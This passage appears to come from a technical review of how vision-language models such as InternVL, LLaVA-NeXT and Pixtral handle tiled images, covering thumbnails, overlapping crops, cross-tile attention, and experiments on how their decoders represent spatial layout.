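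However, some of these numbers are hard to attribute to cut objects. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, and half of the correct answers are "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67 on the table's measure, so the 3 × 3 model's score of 33 suggests that it failed in some more basic way. On TextVQA, all four tiled versions did worse than the single view, although tiles raised the TextVQA score in NVLM. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, no tiled version scored above 30.6, while the single view scored 58.4. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues suggest that simply joining the views into one sequence isn't enough for such tasks.

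Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the thumbnail's role more directly, using a model that was already trained. They repeated their token-replacement test on InternVL3.5-8B, but replaced the object's tokens only in the thumbnail or only in the tiles.

| Object's tokens replaced in | Loss in drawing boxes | Loss in naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | 9.7 points | 6.6 points |
| Thumbnail only | 36.4 points | 9.5 points |
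| Both | 61.4 points | 50.1 points |

Losing the thumbnail's copy of the object cut the model's box accuracy by half, while losing the more detailed copy in the tiles did much less harm. Box coordinates refer to the whole image, and the thumbnail's tokens already have positions on that scale. To use the tiles instead, the decoder has to convert positions within a tile to positions in the image and, for a cut object, also join the pieces.

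Either copy of an object, in the thumbnail or in the tiles, was nearly enough for naming it. This suggests that cutting an object should do little harm to recognition if the thumbnail shows it clearly. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues did not analyze cut objects separately from those inside one tile, although their data would allow it. If the decoder relies on the thumbnail because the tiles hold only pieces, the loss from editing the thumbnail should be largest for cut objects.

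The thumbnail works least well for small objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that box accuracy for small objects fell by 64.8% without the thumbnail's copy and by 54.3% without the copy in the tiles, so the model needed both. For large objects, removing the copy in the tiles could slightly improve the boxes.

When InternVL cuts a photograph into 3 × 2 tiles, an object 60 pixels wide in the tiles is only 20 pixels wide in the thumbnail, where each visual token is 28 pixels wide. If a tile border cuts the object, the decoder receives two detailed pieces and one whole copy that is narrower than a token. Borders cut large objects most often, but those objects also remain clearest in the thumbnail.

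Models that zoom in on details have a similar problem, because they encode each enlarged crop separately. *ResVision* reports that the model located a crop within the full image with 40% to 48% accuracy when it received the crop alone in a later step, and with 72% accuracy when it received the crop together with the full image. The method also enlarged the full image beforehand, which may explain part of the gain.

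### Overlapping crops and varied grids

Another remedy is to let neighbouring tiles share a strip of the image. Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does this with overlapping crops. A patch beside the edge of one crop then has neighbours on both sides in the next crop. Molmo passes only one copy of each patch to the decoder, so the overlap gives the encoder more context without repeating patches in the decoder's sequence.

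If neighboring tiles overlap by at least an object's width and height, at least one tile contains the whole object. Suppose the tiles are 448 pixels wide and overlap by 56, so a new tile starts every 392 pixels. An object 50 pixels wide that starts at pixel 430 crosses the right edge of the first tile, at 448, but the second tile runs from 392 to 840 and contains all of it. The same reasoning applies vertically.

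Shi and colleagues prove a version of this rule for people who split an image before sending it to a model. Splitting can't lower the expected share of objects found if no piece has a lower resolution than the original view and the pieces overlap by one object. The proof assumes that more tokens per object and less surrounding content never make the model worse on average. If either the resolution or the overlap condition fails, some model that satisfies these assumptions would miss objects it found in the whole image.

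The experiments covered 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. On architectural drawings, following the rule raised the share of objects found from 62% to 90% with Gemini 3.8 and from 85% to 98% with Gemini 4. These gains don't measure the value of overlap alone, because the rule also gives each object more visual tokens. The gains also come from separate requests, where no decoder has to combine the pieces.

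With 448-pixel tiles, a 56-pixel overlap makes the encoder process about (448/392)² = 1.31 times as many pixels for a large image. Only objects no wider than the overlap are guaranteed to appear whole in at least one tile. A wider object can still be cut in every tile, though the patches near each cut have a little more of it as context.

Mini-Monkey, a small model for reading documents, instead cuts the same image with more than one grid. It chooses grids whose lines don't coincide, so an object that one grid cuts may be whole in another. For example, a two-column grid has a border halfway across the image, and a three-column grid has borders at one third and two thirds. An object narrower than a sixth of the image's width can't be cut by a column border in both grids.

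Tiling an image with two different grids can still leave an object cut in both, because one grid may cut it with a vertical border and the other with a horizontal one. For example, a small object halfway across the image and a third of the way down lies on the vertical border of a 2 × 2 grid and on a horizontal border of a 3 × 3 grid, so no tile in either grid contains all of it. The choice of grids also matters, because grids with two and four columns share a border in the middle and both cut an object there.

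### Attention between tiles

Overlapping tiles and varied grids are meant to keep an object in one piece. TextMonkey, a document-reading model, and HiRes-LLaVA instead let the encoder exchange information between tiles. TextMonkey's attention windows shift from layer to layer, so a window can cover parts of neighbouring tiles.

HiRes-LLaVA adds a module to four late layers of its encoder, the 19th to the 22nd. In each of these layers, the module works as follows:

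1. It joins the tiles' vectors into one map of the whole image.
2. A filter that covers 3 × 3 patches mixes each patch with its immediate neighbours, including those across a border.
3. In parallel, the module shrinks the map, lets all parts of it attend to each other with a two-dimensional rotary position code, and enlarges it again.
4. It adds the two results, cuts the map back into tiles, and adds each piece to that tile's ordinary output.

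The shrinking in step 3 avoids full attention between all the patches of a large image, which would require the computation that tiling is meant to save. As a result, only coarse information passes between distant parts of an object. Fine detail can cross the border only through the 3 × 3 filter, which reaches one patch further in each of the four layers. The model processes the object's two halves separately for the first 18 layers.

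Huang and colleagues trained versions of HiRes-LLaVA with and without the module and tested them on four sets of questions about text and documents. The module raised the average score only slightly, from 52.9% to 53.6%. Three scores rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and DocVQA fell by 0.4. Adding learned separators between the tiles then raised the average by another 1.8 points, so for these questions, knowing how the tiles fit together may have mattered more than repairing the vectors at their borders. Most answers on a page probably lie inside one tile, so these tests can't show how well the module repairs the few that a border cuts.

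Sun and colleagues write that modules of this kind are rarely used in commercial models and usually lack large-scale pretraining. Qwen2.5-VL has a related design and was trained at large scale. The attention windows in most of its encoder's layers cut objects much as tile borders do, but four layers span the whole image, and the position code never restarts. Its uniform accuracy on the Sudoku images suggests that four whole-image layers are enough to relate whole objects. Testing it on EntityGrid-QA would show whether they are also enough for cut objects and add the untiled comparison that the benchmark lacks.

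## Do spatial mechanisms found in untiled models hold when the image is tiled?

Most of the evidence about how decoders tell left from right comes from images that the model encoded in one piece. Some of the models tested normally tile images, but researchers switched tiling off to simplify the experiment. Cui and colleagues repeated their position-code edits with tiling on in one model, InternVL3-2B, which has neither row separators nor tile tags.

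### Why researchers switch tiling off

In their main runs, Cui and colleagues gave InternVL3-2B a single tile of 448 × 448 pixels, which its encoder divides into a 32 × 32 grid of patches. Reversing the column numbers in this grid gives each patch the number it would have if the image were flipped horizontally. With several tiles, reversing the numbers inside each tile doesn't have this effect, because the tiles stay in place.

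A single tile is far from this model's usual input. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left InternVL's number of tiles unchanged for 70.2% of questions, so even a small photograph can get many tiles. With the usual limit of twelve tiles, a 4:3 photograph exactly fits a 4 × 3 grid and also gets a thumbnail, which makes 13 × 256 = 3,328 visual tokens. In the main runs, resizing squeezed the same photograph into a square, which became 256 tokens.

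However, a single tile is almost identical to the thumbnail, since both are the whole image shrunk to 448 × 448 pixels. A single-tile experiment therefore shows what InternVL3 does when it has only the thumbnail. The result should carry over to normal use for answers the model gets from the thumbnail, but it is weak evidence about how the decoder relates one tile to another.

### InternVL3-2B with its usual tiles

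Cui and colleagues then ran InternVL3-2B with up to twelve tiles and a thumbnail. They reversed the encoder's column numbers within each tile and within the thumbnail. In the decoder, they mirrored the position ids across the whole image, which also reversed the order of the tile columns. In a separate edit, they mirrored only the token order. The table gives the share of left-right answers that changed, among questions the model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

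| Edit | Single tile (244 questions) | Usual tiles and thumbnail (246 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder columns mirrored | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| Decoder position ids mirrored | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Token order mirrored | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The results barely differ, although the tiled images can have thirteen times as many visual tokens. The thumbnail is the most likely reason. Suppose a photograph has four columns of tiles, with a cup in the leftmost column and a plate in the rightmost. Each tile and the thumbnail are 16 visual tokens wide, and all column numbers start at 0.

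```
                          cup               plate
tiles, original code      tile 0, col 11    tile 3, col 4
tiles, mirrored code      tile 0, col 4     tile 3, col 11
thumbnail, original       col 2             col 13
thumbnail, mirrored       col 13            col 2
```

The cup is originally to the left of the plate. The edit moves each object only within its own tile, so the cup is still on the left according to the tiles, but the two objects change sides in the thumbnail. For pairs like this, a decoder that got positions from the tiles should keep its answer, while one that relied on the thumbnail should reverse it. Since 86.2% of the answers changed, the decoder probably relied mostly on the thumbnail.

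This explanation needs a direct test, because Cui and colleagues edited the thumbnail and the tiles together. An experimenter could mirror the code in the thumbnail alone, then in the tiles alone. If the explanation is right, editing the thumbnail should reverse nearly as many answers as editing both, and editing the tiles should reverse few, except for pairs of objects within one tile. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in one view at a time, and InternVL3.5's box accuracy fell far more when they replaced the tokens in the thumbnail than when they replaced them in the tiles.

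The thumbnail also limits what the decoder-side edits can show. Mirroring the tile order changed few answers, but the thumbnail's encoder code still gave the correct layout. The decoder might use tile order without a thumbnail.

### Two tiles without a thumbnail

To test this, Cui and colleagues split each image into two side-by-side tiles and left out the thumbnail. Accuracy on left-right questions fell from 73.1% to 66.7%. Swapping the two tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%. The percentages fit a set of 108 questions with 79, 72 and 68 correct answers, so the swap led to a net loss of four correct answers.

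The swap had a clearer effect on the model's confidence, lowering the average log-odds of the correct answer by 0.643 (95% interval 0.395 to 0.901). For a typical question, the odds of the correct answer fell to about 53% of their previous value. The decoder therefore uses the order of the tiles, but the effect is usually too small to change its answer.

If the decoder relied on tile order alone, swapping the tiles should reverse nearly every answer about two objects in different tiles. If half of the questions were of this kind and the model had answered two thirds of them correctly, a full reversal would have lowered overall accuracy from 66.7% to 50%. It fell to 63.0%. Cui and colleagues do not report which objects were in different tiles. Scoring those questions separately would show whether the average hides a strong effect on them.

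Tile order may matter here because it indicates left and right more directly than token order within a single tile does. A single tile enters the decoder row by row, so the higher of two objects usually comes first, whichever side it is on. With two side-by-side tiles, everything in the left half of the image comes before everything in the right half. The encoder also can't compare objects in different tiles. The swap changed position ids and token order together, so it doesn't show which of them the decoder used.

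The 6.4-point loss from splitting the image is harder to interpret. The border between tiles can cut through objects, and the encoder's columns restart halfway across the image. InternVL3 also normally gets a thumbnail whenever an image has more than one tile, so an input without one was unfamiliar.

Training a model without a thumbnail doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model, one version of which was trained on 2 × 2 tiles with no thumbnail. On one test, that version's rate of hallucinated answers was 86%, compared with 18–26% for other versions. The paper notes that the encoder never processed the complete scene, but it also names a poorly trained projector as a suspected cause and cautions against attributing the whole decline to tiling.

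A cleaner test of the thumbnail's role would be to swap the same two tiles with and without the thumbnail. If the thumbnail explains why the decoder-side edits changed so little under the usual tiling, adding it should remove most of the loss caused by the swap.

### What LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT have in common

LLaVA-NeXT has tiles and row separators, and LLaVA-1.5 has neither. Two studies compared these models, and each found that image information moves through the decoder in similar stages in both.

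Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to identify a dog's breed from the last token of the prompt at each layer. They changed the prompt and measured where the probes became less accurate. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 1 to 4 carried image information that hardly depended on the prompt's wording. Layers 5 to 11 combined the image with the question, layers 12 to 15 formed the answer, and later layers prepared the answer's wording.

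LLaVA-NeXT had nearly the same pattern, even though it receives about four times as many visual tokens and its decoder was trained on different data. Qwen2-VL went through the same stages at different depths. It began combining the image and the question by layer 2, and its reasoning stage ran from about layer 10 to layer 20. Yu and Lee conclude that the decoder's architecture affects the timing more than the format of the visual tokens does.

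A model can identify a dog's breed without knowing where the dog is, so this result is not evidence about layout. LLaVA-NeXT could locate objects quite differently from LLaVA-1.5 and still have the same stages in this test.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested two LLaVA-1.5 models and two LLaVA-NeXT models on six types of question, including two about layout. One of these asked, for example, whether a door was to the left or right of a bed, and the other asked which part of the image a dog was in. The researchers blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

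In LLaVA-1.5-13B, image information reached the question's tokens in two stages. Blocking this flow in the first few layers lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four question types, including both types about layout. The early loss came mainly from patches outside the relevant objects, and the later loss came mainly from the objects' own patches. The combined information then passed from the question's tokens to the last token. The LLaVA-NeXT models gave similar results.

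The early contribution from background patches also appeared for questions such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, so it can't consist only of position information. It is therefore not clear evidence that bands of position extend across the background.

Blocking attention to a patch removes both its content and its position, so the experiment can't show where the position information came from. Zhang and colleagues also divided the image into object patches and other patches, with no separate group for LLaVA-NeXT's row separators. Their two types of layout question would suit a test that blocks attention only to the separators.

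### Which mechanisms have researchers tested with tiles or separators?

No one appears to have repeated the position-code or band experiments on a tiling model with row separators or tile tags. The evidence for other combinations is uneven.

| Mechanism | Model that normally tiles | Model with row separators |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder position code sets left and right | InternVL3-2B, with and without its usual tiles | not tested |
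| Spatial IDs on object words | LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL models | LLaVA-1.6 and Pixtral |
| Bands of position in the background | not tested | Pixtral, with a different result |
| Objects as containers | InternVL3.5-8B, with mixed results | not tested |
| Corners as anchors for rows | InternVL3.5-8B, probes only | not tested |

### Encoder codes and bands

The explanation of left and right based on the encoder's position code assumes that each column number refers to one place in the image, which isn't true when the image is tiled. In the cup and plate example, the cup is in column 11 of its tile and the plate is in column 4 of its own, so a decoder that compared those numbers without accounting for the tiles' positions would put the plate on the left.

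In a model without a thumbnail, mirroring the encoder's code within each tile should therefore reverse answers about two objects in the same tile, but not answers about objects in different tiles. This prediction could be tested on the two-tile version of InternVL3-2B.

Row separators leave the encoder's position code unchanged but give the decoder another possible source of column information. If LLaVA-NeXT's decoder relies on the separators, mirroring the encoder's position code should reverse fewer answers than in InternVL3. According to Cui and colleagues, the mirroring method works on any model whose position code they can rewrite and whose visual tokens correspond to a known patch grid, even if each tile has its own grid. LLaVA-NeXT meets both conditions.

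The evidence for bands comes from models that encoded each test image as one grid. If the encoder's code restarts in every tile, the bands should restart too:

```
one grid:     L L L L   M M M M   R R R R
two tiles:    L L M M R R  |  L L M M R R
```

This prediction is most likely to hold for encoders with learned position vectors. With rotary codes, the bands form partly through attention to the objects, so a tile can't form a band around an object it doesn't contain.

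*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment on images of three squares in a row, with the whole row shifted left or right. The researchers trained a probe to identify the left, middle and right squares from the encoder's vectors for the left-shifted row, then tested it on the right-shifted row. In Gemma 3, accuracy never exceeded 10%, compared with 33% for guessing. In Qwen2-VL, it ranged from 17% to 60%, depending on the layer. The probes had learned positions in the image, which no longer matched the order of the squares after the shift.

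The encoder's vectors also contain relative order, but an encoder can represent it only among objects it processes together. If two squares are in different tiles, the decoder can't use either kind of information from those tiles to determine which square is farther left in the full image. The thumbnail can still provide both kinds.

In Pixtral, the only model in the band study with row separators, the decoder appeared to construct the order of the squares itself, but results on photographs complicate this conclusion. The researchers trained probes on Pixtral's visual tokens and added the position directions from these probes to all the tokens, which strengthened the position signal. This corrected 12 of 44 wrong answers, while adding random directions corrected one. They chose the strength of the edit on the same 44 questions, so the effect may be overstated.

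Pixtral's decoder can therefore use position information in the visual tokens, at least when an experimenter strengthens that information. The photographs may be better evidence of Pixtral's normal behaviour than the squares. It answered 90% of the questions about photographs correctly under a strict scoring rule, but only 55% of the questions about squares, whose images were 240 pixels wide.

### Spatial IDs with repeated coordinates

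In the derivation by Kang and colleagues, two patches with the same position code produce the same spatial ID, so repeated tile coordinates should produce repeated IDs.

Their own images offer a convenient test. Each is 896 × 896 pixels and shows objects in the cells of a 4 × 4 grid. Under InternVL's usual rule, the model would cut this image into 2 × 2 tiles, with borders exactly between the cells. Each tile would contain four cells, and the encoder's code would repeat in the other tiles:

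```
A  B | A  B
C  D | C  D
-----+-----
A  B | A  B
C  D | C  D
```

Without a thumbnail, the encoder's code could therefore distinguish only four of the 16 cells. If the object words still had 16 different IDs, the decoder must have added information about the tiles. Kang and colleagues extracted IDs from several InternVL models but did not compare versions with and without a thumbnail.

Kang and colleagues' work on video suggests that a decoder can add this kind of information. LLaVA-Video encodes frames separately, so a patch's position code shows where it is in a frame but not which frame it is in. They still found temporal IDs on object words, and editing these IDs moved the model's answers towards "before" or "after". LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 receive the video's length and number of frames as text before the visual tokens. Kang and colleagues conclude that the IDs can form without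 an explicit position code for time.

In LLaVA-Video, the directions for time and horizontal position were also well separated in a test with eight frames and three positions within the frame. By analogy, a decoder could use one part of an ID for the tile and another for the position within that tile. This is only a prediction, and it may not hold because tiles form a grid whose width can vary, while frames follow a single order.

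Spatial IDs are the spatial mechanism with the best evidence in models with markers. Song and colleagues reversed most answers about pictures in LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) by swapping the IDs of two objects. So the final step, in which the decoder uses locations attached to words, seems to work in a model with both tiles and row separators, although the experiment doesn't show where the IDs came from.

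### Containers and corner anchors

The container account assumes that an object's tokens occupy one region of a grid, whose edges the decoder converts into a box. When a model lists tiles one after another, a tile border can split this region into pieces that are far apart in the sequence. Without a thumbnail, some boxes would probably stop at the border or cover only one piece. LLaVA-NeXT reassembles the tiles into one grid, where the pieces are next to each other again, so the container should be easier to recover.

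Evidence from InternVL3.5-8B, run with its usual tiles and thumbnail, is mixed. The model's boxes for an object stayed accurate when the object's interior was replaced, as the container account predicts, but not when its tokens were shuffled. The model may use containers mainly in the thumbnail, where the object is whole. Shuffling an object's tokens only in the thumbnail, and then only in the tiles, would test this.

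Corner anchors should work less well on tiled images. LLaVA-1.5 has one grid with four corners, but a 4 × 3 tiling with a thumbnail has 13 grids and 52 corners. The corners could mark the rows inside each tile, but they don't show how the tiles fit together.

In LLaVA-NeXT, tile corners could even be misleading. Suppose an image fills 2 × 2 tiles, each with 24 × 24 visual tokens. A reassembled row is 48 tokens wide, but the top-right corner of the top-left tile is in column 23, counting from 0. A decoder that treated this corner as the end of a row would infer a width of 24. The row separator marks the correct end, after all 48 tokens.

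An experimenter could use this conflict to test which signal the decoder uses. They could overwrite the tile corners with neutral vectors in one run and move the row separators in another, asking the model to draw boxes each time. If the separators have replaced the corners as anchors, only moving the separators should shift the boxes. The same experiment should be run first on LLaVA-1.5's corners, because the evidence about them comes only from probes.
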